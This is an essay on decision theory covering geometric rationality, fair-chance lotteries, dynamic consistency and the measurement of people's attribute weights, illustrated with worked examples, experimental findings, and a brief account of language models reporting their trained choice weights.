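The two AIs can compromise by tossing a coin and then building an ordinary VNM agent with whichever goal wins. One participant mentioned a proposal of this kind by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI's utility function depends on a coin toss. Another said more generally that if the parties can agree on a point on the Pareto frontier, they can also agree on a procedure, which may involve coin tosses, that leads to that point and always produces a VNM agent.

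Wei Dai accepted that this works but found it unsatisfying. The two AIs have to work out for themselves which lottery they want, and the agent they then build pursues either paperclips or staples and does not share their joint preference for an even chance. Wei Dai argued that if people can satisfy their preferences only by using a coin to choose a VNM agent, those preferences are not VNM-rational. Someone asked whether there was a definition of joint preferences, since the argument seems to require one.

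The coin toss seems sufficient for two AIs that need to make one agreement, whether or not they have joint preferences. It is less clearly sufficient for the student, because she can't build a successor who cares only about medicine. If the coin comes up for medicine, she will still care about music the next morning and will need a reason to abide by the result.

### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on agent foundations, has proposed a theory under which an agent can strictly prefer such lotteries. An ordinary weighted sum takes the arithmetic mean of an agent's value functions. Garrabrant uses the geometric mean, which multiplies numbers together instead of adding them. An agent is geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by

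EU₁^*w*₁ × EU₂^*w*₂ × … × EUₙ^*w*ₙ,

where EU₁ is the lottery's expected utility according to the first value function, and so on. Each function takes values between 0 and 1, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. If there is only one function, this is ordinary expected utility, so every VNM agent whose utilities lie in that range is geometrically rational. With equal weights and two functions, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so we can rank lotteries by the product alone. (This is the Nash bargaining solution with a disagreement point of zero.)

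In the merger case, making only paperclips or only staples scores 1 × 0 = 0, while an even lottery between them scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The even lottery is still best when the two goals have different chances of success, such as 90% and 91%. The theory thus gives one definition of the joint preference that Wei Dai had in mind.

In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob may get a job offer in California, where he would much rather live than in either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. Suppose Alice's utilities are 0.5 for Atlanta, 0.2 for Boston and 0.2 for California, and Bob's are 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The offer has an 80% chance of coming. They agree to go to California if it does, and must choose where to go if it doesn't.

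| Option | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.2132 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

If California were not an option, the couple would prefer Boston to Atlanta. Once they have an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback. Mixing the same chance of California into both options has reversed their preference, which violates the independence axiom. The preference reverses because Bob already expects to do well. Changing the fallback from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's expected utility by 30% and lowers Bob's by only about 9%. With these numbers, Atlanta becomes the better fallback when the chance of California exceeds about 18.5%.

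The couple may also strictly prefer to draw lots. Without California, a draw that gives Atlanta a 29% chance has a product of about 0.11, which is higher than Boston's 0.10.

Garrabrant used the example of a couple to make the wish for fairness easier to see, but thinks it also makes sense for individuals to treat their own different kinds of preferences this way. One commenter objected that, by Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum deserves to count as a group's preferences, and that other rules are just methods of making decisions. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. The objection has less force against an individual, who plainly has preferences, whether or not those preferences obey the axioms.

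A more serious difficulty is that the ranking depends on where each utility function has its zero. Suppose we add 0.5 to all of Alice's utilities, so that they are 1 for Atlanta and 0.7 for the other two cities. As VNM utilities, the new numbers describe the same preferences. But the fallback of Atlanta now scores about 0.62 and the fallback of Boston 0.63, so the couple should choose Boston. The zero has the same role here as the disagreement point in bargaining, and it is just as hard to define for a single agent.

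It also matters that the theory averages over chance before multiplying. The logarithm of the geometric mean is a weighted sum of the logarithms of expected utilities. If we instead took the logarithm of each outcome's utility and then averaged, the result would be an ordinary VNM utility function, which would never favour a coin toss over both its results.

Another commenter tried to derive the product from a single goal. Suppose someone wants to complete a puzzle with two missing pieces, and has one value for each piece, which scores a place by the chance of finding that piece there. If those chances are independent, the chance of finding both pieces is their product. But this doesn't justify tossing coins. If one place certainly has only the first piece and another certainly has only the second, a coin toss between them gives each value an expected score of 0.5. The product of those scores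 is 0.25, but the person has no chance of completing the puzzle.

### Would the mother toss again?

An agent that prefers a coin toss to either outcome has to decide what to do once the coin has landed. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat outright to either child. She tosses, and Abby wins. Ben then argues that she should toss again, because she has just shown that she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to Abby.

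If the mother looks only at what can still happen, Ben is right. Suppose she values chances as the function *V* did in the kidney case, with *λ* = 0.4, so that handing over the treat is worth 1 and a fair toss is worth 1.1. After the first toss, she can give Abby the treat, for 1, or toss again, for 1.1. She faces the same choice after every later toss, so she keeps tossing and neither child gets the treat. If each toss lowers her utility by 0.05, three tosses lose her 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 that a fair toss adds over simply handing over the treat.

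Bradley and Stefánsson give an example with three people in which the problem arises without a second toss. A planner can give a good to Robbie or toss a coin to decide which of two other people gets it, though the winner would benefit slightly less than Robbie would. If the difference is small enough, someone who wants to spread chances more equally will prefer the toss, because it gives two people a chance instead of one. But once the coin has landed, only one of those two is due to receive the good, and giving it to Robbie would do slightly more good. A planner who looks only ahead will therefore give it to Robbie. If she foresees this, she has no reason to toss the coin.

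### Paying a penny to change the plan

These examples raise the worry that someone could exploit an agent with fair-chance preferences. The child with circular preferences was money-pumped when it paid to trade back to where it started. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts such a loss as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knew in advance what choices it would face. Using this stricter test, Gustafsson defends independence as well as completeness and transitivity, but finds only an almost-money-pump argument for continuity.

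We can try to build one for Alice and Bob. A bookmaker asks which fallback they want, and they choose Atlanta. The job offer doesn't come. The bookmaker then offers to let them go to Boston instead for a penny. If they compare the cities afresh, Boston scores 0.10 and Atlanta 0.05, so they pay. They end up going to Boston a penny poorer, although they could have chosen it as their fallback for free.

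A couple who know all this in advance can use what Gustafsson calls backward induction, which means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account now. They can see that choosing Atlanta would mean going to Boston and losing a penny, so they choose Boston at the start. This saves the penny, but they give up the plan they like best. They would therefore pay a small fee for a contract binding them to go to Atlanta if the offer fell through. A VNM agent whose utilities stay the same would never need such a contract.

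Bradley and Stefánsson identify two assumptions behind arguments of this kind, which they call Consequentialism and Reduction. Under Consequentialism, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, a choice should depend only on what could happen later. Under Reduction, an agent should value a plan exactly as it would value a single act that led to the same results with the same probabilities. An agent that violates independence can't satisfy both assumptions and always carry out the plan it preferred at the start.

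### Keeping to the plan

Machina gives up the first assumption. In the retelling by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (*When Fair Isn't Fair*, 2020), the mother tells Ben, "sorry kid, you had your chance." She still takes into account the risk Ben ran of losing when she decides what to do next. Decision theorists call an agent resolute if it takes past risks into account in this way and so carries out its original plan. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) argue that resolute choice can make a preference for fair procedures consistent over time without the agent having to bind itself in advance.

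Bradley and Stefánsson explain why the mother might care about a risk that is over, which can seem arbitrary. If she tosses again only when Abby wins, Ben's overall chance of getting the treat is three quarters and Abby's is one quarter, so a second toss would undo the equal chances that the first one gave them. The function *V* assigns these unequal chances a lower value than a single fair toss.

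That explanation depends on what the mother would have done if Ben had won. If she would also have tossed again for Abby's sake, each child's overall chance would still be a half, and the second toss would be pointless but not unfair. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another reason that would cover this case, which is that the treat belongs to Abby once she has won the toss. This is convincing for children, but it is harder to see how the student's career could come to belong to medicine.

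Garrabrant's reply to the money pump is similar to Machina's. When the job offer falls through, Alice and Bob don't want to switch to Boston, because Bob's preferences did very well in the possible worlds where the offer came. They therefore refuse to pay the penny. Garrabrant calls them "updateless", meaning that they don't drop those worlds from their reasoning when they learn that they aren't in one. One critic saw this as a refusal to learn from evidence, but the couple do know that the offer fell through. They just don't let it change how much each of them should give up for the other.

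Garrabrant's reply goes further than Machina's because it applies even when the couple never made a plan. Suppose they accept the job in California without discussing a fallback, and the offer is then withdrawn. They can still go to Atlanta, on the grounds that they would have planned to if they had thought about it earlier.

But what they would have planned depends on when they imagine making the plan. Suppose that a year earlier the chance of California was only 10%. If they had picked a single fallback city then, they would have picked Boston, by 0.11 to 0.09. On the day they thought the offer was 80% likely, they would have picked Atlanta. Anyone who gives this reply must therefore explain which earlier moment counts. A couple who actually made a plan can say it is the moment they agreed to it, so the reply is more convincing for actual plans than for imaginary ones.

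### Other ways to be fair to Alice

One of Garrabrant's commenters proposed keeping the VNM axioms by letting utility depend on whether the job offer comes, which is another way of redescribing the outcomes. The couple could then use Bob's utility function and choose California if the offer comes, or use Alice's and choose Atlanta if it doesn't, without violating independence.

It works for this one choice, but the couple's preferences also depend on how likely the offer was. If the offer had a 10% chance and fell through, they would rather have planned to go to Boston. The utility of living in Atlanta after a failed offer must depend on the earlier probability of the offer, just as the value of winning the sweet depended on each child's chance. The commenter thought it more natural for agents to care about events than about probabilities, but a function that matched all the couple's preferences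 would have to include both.

Another commenter objected that the couple could both do better if Bob compensated Alice. Suppose that either can give up utility to raise the other's by the same amount. The plan with Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice 0.26 and Bob 0.82. The plan with Boston as the fallback gives Alice 0.20 and Bob 0.90. If Bob then gives up 0.07 to Alice, she has 0.27 and he has 0.83, so both prefer this to the plan with Atlanta.

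Garrabrant agreed that if the couple could exchange utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and share the gains afterwards. The example is about where to spend the rest of their lives because compensation might not be possible for something so large. That seems a fair answer, but it limits how often geometric rationality is useful to an individual. Someone who gives up an evening of music for work can usually make up for it at the weekend. A person who faces many small choices can use the same weights in all of them and still do something for each value. The case for a lottery is strongest for rare, large choices like the student's, where the losing value gets almost nothing and later choices can't make up for it.

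### Plans that leave everyone worse off

If an agent reapplies the geometric mean at each choice, it can do worse by all its values. This follows from a general problem with ex ante prioritarianism, the view that we should give extra weight to people whose expected well-being is lower. One version of this view adds up the logarithms of people's expected utilities, which ranks lotteries the same way as the geometric mean with equal weights.

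Suppose an agent maximizes the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities, and a coin toss determines which of two choices it will face. In both, it can give each person a utility of 0.5. The alternative is 0.8 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob after heads, and the reverse after tails. Once the coin has landed, the agent chooses the equal option, because its product is 0.25 and the unequal option's is 0.24. Each person's expected utility is therefore 0.5, but it would have been 0.55 if the agent had always chosen the unequal option. Every function that gives extra weight to the worse off leads to the same result for some set of numbers.

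For any single choice, ex ante prioritarianism satisfies the Pareto condition, because an option that raises everyone's expected well-being always scores higher. But it violates a sequential version of the condition, under which an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan gives everyone a higher expected well-being. The Nash rule also violates this version when an agent applies it to one menu at a time.

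An agent that keeps to the best plan avoids this. Before the toss, always choosing the unequal option scores 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, while always choosing the equal one scores 0.25. But if the coin lands heads, the agent must then give Alice 0.8 and Bob 0.3, even though it could give them 0.5 each and now knows that Bob will be the one to lose out. This is hard to accept for someone who thinks that helping people matters more the worse off they are, but easier if Alice and Bob stand for two values of one agent, because then no actual person is badly off.

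It is also hard to choose the point from which an agent should evaluate plans. The agent might start from the first choice it ever faced. But suppose Alice chooses after heads and Bob after tails, and neither has made a choice before. Each would then evaluate only the current choice and take the equal option, so their expected utilities would again be 0.5. We could start from the beginning of time instead, but people who might never have existed may not have had any expected well-being then. It is just as unclear how a single agent's plan should treat music if the plan starts before the agent cared about music.

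### What people do after the draw

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people behave like Machina's mother. In each task, the subject helped to divide 20 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive $10. A computer had already allocated ten tickets, often unequally, and the subject allocated the other ten. If the computer had given all its tickets to the first family, a subject who wanted to equalise the families' overall chances would give the other ten to the second.

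In some tasks, the experimenters later told subjects that the winning ticket was among their own ten, without saying which, and unexpectedly let them reallocate those tickets. In the example, the second family is now certain to win unless the tickets are reallocated. A subject like Machina's mother will leave them alone, because the first family has had its chance. If the subject instead divides them five and five, the first family's overall chance becomes 75%, since it would also have won if the winning ticket had been one of the computer's. Bradley and Stefánsson warned that a second toss would create the same imbalance.

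Most subjects reallocated. In the main version they changed 68.3% of their choices, usually to an even split. Across four versions, the most common pattern by far, at 44.3% of cases, was to equalise the overall chances at first and then divide the live tickets equally. Subjects equalised the overall chances and then kept to that allocation, as a resolute agent would, in only 17.2% of cases. Earlier experience with both kinds of task made little difference.

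Some subjects would accept a cost to change the plan. In a version with incentives, they kept their new allocation 56% of the time when returning to the original would have made the prize 10 cents larger. This resembles paying a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, except that the family would bear the cost. It isn't quite a money pump by Gustafsson's definition, because the subjects didn't know when they first chose that they could later change their minds.

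A further experiment let 72 subjects decide in advance whether to give up the chance to revise. If they saw revision as a temptation, those most prone to it should have been the most eager to prevent it. Overall, subjects chose to commit 40.6% of the time and to stay flexible 30.2% of the time, and said they didn't care the rest of the time. But those who had twice moved from equal overall chances to an even split of the live tickets chose commitment only 17% of the time and flexibility more than half the time. Those who had never revised chose commitment more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer again.

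Another 46 subjects had to say in advance what to do with their tickets if one of them turned out to be the winner. In 57% of these plans they asked for an even split, and in 16% they kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people follow a simple rule of treating people equally when only luck has made a difference between them. They apply it to whatever is still undecided and don't notice, or don't mind, that doing so twice makes the overall chances unequal. Several subjects explained their revisions by writing that they had done the same as before.

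People may revise their choices less often when they have something to gain or lose. Andreoni and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, Trautmann and van de Kuilen's *Process fairness, outcome fairness, and dynamic consistency*, players did not change their choices very often after the uncertainty was resolved. Each player had a selfish interest in the result, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to fairness.

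The simple rule does little harm when someone is dividing tickets between two families, because one family still gets the money. But it would be disastrous for the student to apply it to her own values. Suppose she tosses a coin between medicine and music, and tosses again each year because she decides that the losing career deserves another even chance. The probability that she spends her first ten years in the same career is one in 512. If she needs that long in one career to become any good at it, she will almost certainly fail at both, whereas sticking to a single toss would have given each an even chance.

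## How well people can report their own weights

Wei Dai thought Nisan's theorem was hard to apply, partly because people have to choose weights and partly because they can't find their value functions by introspection. Without those functions, they have nothing to multiply by the weights and add up.

The parent with one sweet might not know everything she values. Perhaps she tends to give in to whichever child is noisier, and has never noticed how much she cares about quiet. She might know that she values keeping promises but not how to score them, because she can't say whether breaking a promise about a sweet is half as bad as breaking one about a birthday party, or a tenth as bad. Or she might know all this and still not know how much weight she gives to promises. Another participant in the discussion replied that decision analysts already work on drawing out people's values, and that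 the difficulties are mostly psychological, not mathematical. Much of the analysts' experimental work has been about weights.

### Asking for weights

The simplest method is direct rating, in which people score the importance of each attribute, for instance out of 100. In a version called SMART, they give the least important attribute 10 points and rate the others against it.

"How important is salary?" has no definite answer, because how much salary should count in a choice depends on how much the salaries differ. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) imagines a job seeker whose most important goal is to maximise salary, but who would not accept an otherwise worse job for an extra ten Finnish marks.

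Suppose a job seeker cares only about salary and holidays, and always values an extra day of holiday as much as an extra 500 in salary. The jobs on offer pay between 50,000 and 60,000 and give between 20 and 30 days of holiday. We score each attribute from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. Going from the worst holidays to the best is worth 5,000 to her, and going from the worst salary to the best is worth 10,000, so salary should have twice the weight of holidays. If she then gets an offer of 90,000, the salary range grows to 40,000, and salary should have eight times the weight of holidays. Her preferences are the same, but the ratio of the weights is four times as large because the salary scale now covers four times as much money.

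If she kept the old weights, she would treat ten days of holiday as worth 20,000. She would choose a job with 60,000 and 30 days over one with 70,000 and 20 days, by 1.5 points to 1, although the extra holiday is worth only 5,000 to her.

Swing weighting avoids this by including the range in the question. The job seeker imagines a job with both the worst salary and the worst holidays on offer, and says which of the two she would rather raise to its best level. She gives that improvement 100 points and rates the other improvement relative to it. With the original offers, she should give 100 points to salary and 50 to holidays.

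With trade-off questions, she does not have to judge importance at all. The analyst describes a job with 60,000 and 20 days, and asks what salary would make a job with 30 days equally good. If she says 55,000, she would give up half the salary range for the whole holiday range, so holidays have half the weight of salary. (This assumes that each extra 1,000 matters equally to her.)

These questions are all about sure outcomes. To find weights for a VNM utility function, the analyst can offer gambles instead, as we did for the traveller's holidays. Suppose the job seeker is indifferent between two options. The first is a job with the best salary and the worst holidays. The second is a gamble with a 2/3 chance of a job that is best on both and a 1/3 chance of one that is worst on both. If her utility function is additive and the two weights are scaled to sum to 1, her weight on salary is 2/3.

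### Weights that ignore the range

People adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found too little adjustment both when they inferred the weights by regression and when people stated ratios directly, though the error was smaller with regression. They measured adjustment with an index that is 0 for none and 1 for full adjustment. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

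The size of the error depends on the question people are asked. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments, and Monat gives the index for each.

| Method | What people judge | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | How much each change from worst to best matters | 0.62 |
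| Trade-off questions | Which options are equally good | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of the range when the task makes them compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another.

Even an index of 0.62 can lead to a bad choice. In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs $16,100 and a Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is better in every other way. A third car is priced between them. If we score each attribute from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, the Cavalier scores 7 and the Accord 3 because of a $200 difference in price. With weights fully adjusted for the range, the Accord wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. But with the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9. Monat accepts that poor adjustment often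 doesn't change the final choice. It matters most when the options are close together on an attribute with a high weight.

People may be right about their weights despite these results. Someone who rates price as very important may be thinking of the prices cars usually sell for, and the mistake may be to apply that rating to a range of $200. After two experiments, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the set of options changes in an unimportant way. Monat describes supporting evidence from six experiments by Beattie and Baron. In five, the weights did not respond to the range. The range had a substantial effect in the sixth, where the attributes were leadership and interpersonal skills, measured on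 arbitrary scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

Monat therefore proposes letting people set the ends of each scale from their own experience. Someone choosing between televisions that cost from $5,050 to $5,200 might score $6,000 as 0 and $4,000 as 10, and could then use ordinary importance ratings as weights. This would work well if people had a stable range in mind and could state it. Von Nitzsch and Weber found some reason for doubt, since weights based on people's intuitive range were no better than weights for the other ranges they tried.

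### Weights that grow when an attribute is split

The weight of an objective should equal the total weight of its parts. If pay consists of salary and pension, for example, listing the two separately should not change how much pay counts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* by asking people to weight three objectives divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. This happened with several methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

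In a later experiment with two objectives, reported by Pöyhönen, participants gave the second an average weight of 0.53 when neither was divided into attributes. The average rose to 0.64 when the first was divided into two attributes and the second into four. One participant, however, gave the second objective nearly the same weight, 0.77 when neither was divided and 0.79 when both were. In a fuller report of this work, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight.

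They suggest that people's numbers mainly reflect the order in which they rank the attributes, not how much more one matters than another. This could explain why splitting an attribute raises its total weight. Suppose someone gives 100 points to the most important attribute, 90 to the next and 80 to the one after that. If pay comes first and holidays second, pay has a weight of 100/190, or about 0.53. If we split pay into salary and pension, and the person ranks salary first, holidays second and pension third, pay's total weight rises to 180/270, or about 0.67.

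It would also explain why different methods give different weights. In *On the Convergence of Multiattribute Weighting Methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2001) had each participant apply five methods to a decision, using options and attributes the participant had supplied. According to Pöyhönen, people tend to move in roughly even steps from whatever number they start with. Someone who starts by giving 10 points to the least important of four attributes might give the others 20, 40 and 70. If the same person started by giving 100 to the most important, they might give the others 90, 80 and 70. The most important attribute gets 50% of the total weight by the first method and 29% by the second.

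People report their weights no more reliably in words than in numbers. In one popular method, people can describe one attribute as "strongly more important" than another, and the analyst converts the phrase into a ratio. Participants used the phrase in 22% of comparisons when it stood for a ratio of 5 and in 18% when it stood for 2.33.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) offers another explanation. People may start by giving equal weight to each attribute they are shown and then adjust too little towards their real preferences. In *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* (2018), Marttunen, Belton and Lienert looked for such effects in 61 real decisions about energy and the environment. They found signs that the structure of the list affected the weights, but no evidence of a general tendency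 to weight objectives equally. They also note that in earlier experiments the splitting effect persisted even when researchers told people to avoid it.

Such errors can begin with the list of values. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave too much weight to emissions relative to illness. Emissions presumably mattered to them mostly because they cause illness, but it is hard to work out how much illness a given level of emissions causes, and easier to treat emissions as bad in themselves.

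### Mistaken explanations

The most famous evidence against self-knowledge comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

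In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third said that the words had probably affected them. But for some answers nobody reported an effect, and for others many more students reported an effect than the cue could have influenced.

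Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices but name whatever cause seems plausible, so they are right only when the real cause is also plausible. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They say this largely failed to bias the results, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

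The stocking study is weaker evidence about weights than it may appear. Nobody values stockings for being on the right, so a shopper could be wrong about the effect of position and still know how much she cares about softness and price. Since the pairs were identical, nothing she valued could have determined her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The study also raises a problem for trusting choices over reports, because a researcher who did so would conclude that the shoppers cared about position.

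### Comparing reports with choices

A more direct test compares the weights people say they used with the weights that best fit their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five such studies, with 1,144 participants in total. In the first two, each participant chose between two rental homes 100 times. The homes differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. A third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

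For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the stated weights and the fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two rise exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The researchers also described the task to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the homes was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher figure.

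About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, so they could score well just by naming it. But without these participants the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82, and 0.52 for films.

People might have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to report the participant's weights accurately. These observers did fairly well, but their average correlation was lower than the original participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their weights that their choices don't reveal. This knowledge might come from introspection, or from memories of earlier decisions and ideas about what sort of person they are. Morris and colleagues think memory and self-image are unlikely to explain all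 of it, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

Participants knew less about how they had used the attributes. Some people consider only which home is larger, for example, not by how much. Others use a single attribute, or give the same weight to every attribute they consider. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported whether they had used each of these three shortcuts, when guessing would have given about 17%. Only 40% had used none of them and added up graded scores with graded weights. Morris and colleagues argue that many earlier studies underestimated self-knowledge because they assumed everyone did this.

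These findings are compatible with the errors over range and splitting. Participants saw the same nine attributes, with the same ranges, a hundred times before they reported their weights, and they didn't then have to adjust them to a new range or a different list of attributes. A correlation can also be high when the reported weights are badly wrong. If someone's real weights on four attributes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, ratings of 70, 80, 90 and 100 correlate with them perfectly. But the ratings imply that the top attribute counts about 1.4 times as much as the bottom one, when it really counts four times as much.

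Morris and colleagues therefore measured the average gap between stated and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. Stated weights are thus accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 0.13 could reverse a close decision, such as the parent's choice between Alice and Bob.

Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as introspective were not reliably more accurate. The fitted weights are also estimates, and the model behind them assumes that attributes never interact. The conditions may have helped participants, since they saw the attributes listed in a table, which people don't get in everyday decisions, and they were told to pay attention to how they were choosing.

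A student thesis by Farber (2026) found a less favourable result. In it, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and only 12.9% ranked highest the factors that their choices suggested mattered most to them. But 27 choices may be too few to measure one person's weights accurately. Morris and colleagues used 100 because simulations showed that they needed a large number.

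Researchers can't give a person a known set of weights and then test whether the person can report them, but they can do something similar with a language model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each agent had random weights on five attributes, and the training data never stated these weights. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the ones they were using. Without this training, the same models gave answers almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense about such choices can't explain the result.

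Training the models to report the weights of some agents raised the correlation for the other agents to about 0.75. The training also made the models more accurate about weights the researchers had not instilled. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself in that way.

### Weights a person would endorse

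On this evidence, Wei Dai's claim is too strong for repeated choices between options with clearly listed attributes. Many people can report the weights behind such choices fairly well, though not precisely, and they do better when the question specifies the range. But an agent that wants to make better decisions needs to know more than the weights behind its past ones.

Suppose the parent's past choices fit a weight of 0.3 on promises, partly because she gives in when a child cries, but she thinks promises deserve 0.5. If she reports 0.3, she is right about what drives her choices. A comparison of reports with choices would count 0.5 as an error, even though it is the weight she would endorse. An employer might also know exactly how much weight an applicant's accent has had in past decisions and think it should have had none.

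Morris and colleagues asked participants which strategies a person should use to choose, but did not analyse the answers in this paper. They also warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they have a motive not to notice or admit their biases. It is therefore risky to rely on studies of homes and films when asking how much weight someone gives to fairness or promises.

Endorsed weights are also harder to check. Researchers can compare the weights that drive choices with the choices themselves, though these are an imperfect standard. If the parent says that promises deserve a weight of 0.5, her answer can be checked only against what she would say after more thought or when faced with other cases.

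She may also have no weight to report. Perhaps she has never considered how much of the children's happiness a promise is worth. If an analyst asks and she says four points for ten, she may be deciding as she answers. The same could be true of the person whose top attribute had half the total weight by one method and 29% by another. One of these figures may be closer to a weight the person already had, or each method may have led the person to form a different one.

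Pöyhönen recommends that analysts point out such conflicts and let people revise their answers, and reports preliminary evidence from small groups that learning how the methods work reduces the errors. The advice is good on either view, but even if the parent's answers agree after an afternoon of questions, we can't conclude that she had those weights before the questions began.

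## Deciding without exact weights

Questioning may give an agent only a range of weights, but a range is enough for some decisions. Suppose an agent has two values, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, and can determine only that *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

| Option | Scores | Total | Total if *w* = 0.3 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | (8, 2) | 2 + 6*w* | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| *Y* | (3, 6) | 6 − 3*w* | 5.1 | 4.2 |
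| *Z* | (2, 5) | 5 − 3*w* | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The agent can prefer one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. *Y* always scores one point more than *Z*, so the agent can discard *Z*. *X* scores higher than *Y* only if 2 + 6*w* is greater than 6 − 3*w*, which requires *w* to be greater than 4/9. The range contains weights on both sides of 4/9, so this rule doesn't settle the choice between *X* and *Y*.

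*Y* is better than *Z* on both values, so the agent could discard *Z* without using the range. But the range also lets the agent rule out some options on the Pareto frontier. For example, an option that scores (9, 0) is better than *X* on the first value, but its total is lower than *X*'s whenever *w* is below 2/3.

The range also limits how much the agent can lose by choosing wrongly. It loses at most 1.3 points by picking *X*, if *w* is really 0.3, and at most 1.4 by picking *Y*, if *w* is really 0.6. More questioning is worthwhile only if it might show which side of 4/9 the weight is on and the trouble of asking is smaller than such a loss.

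The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rules for choosing among the options that remain. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits an option only if it is best at some weight in the range. The economist Robert Aumann's rule permits an option unless some other option beats it at every weight in the range. The two rules give different results for a compromise that scores (5, 4). The compromise beats *X* if *w* is below 0.4 and *Y* if *w* is above 0.5, so neither beats it at every weight in the range, and Aumann's rule permits it. But it is not the best of the three at any weight, so Levi's rule excludes it. If the agent can toss a fair coin between *X* and *Y*, both rules exclude the compromise, because the toss has expected scores of (5.5, 4).

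### Not knowing a weight and not having one

An agent whose range for *w* is 0.3 to 0.6 might have an exact weight it hasn't discovered, or no exact weight. In the first case, it can treat *w* like any other unknown quantity and maximise its expected total. If every weight in the range is equally likely, the average is 0.45, just above 4/9, so *X* has the higher expected total, 4.70 compared with 4.65. An agent with no exact weight can't use this method, because there is no unknown fact to assign probabilities to.

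Averaging also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we fix the weight on the first value at 1, so the weight on the second is (1 − *w*)/*w*. This leaves the ratios unchanged, but the average weight on the second value is now about 1.31, and *Y* scores higher, by about 10.9 to 10.6. An agent that is unsure of its weights therefore faces the same normalisation problem as someone who is unsure which moral theory is true.

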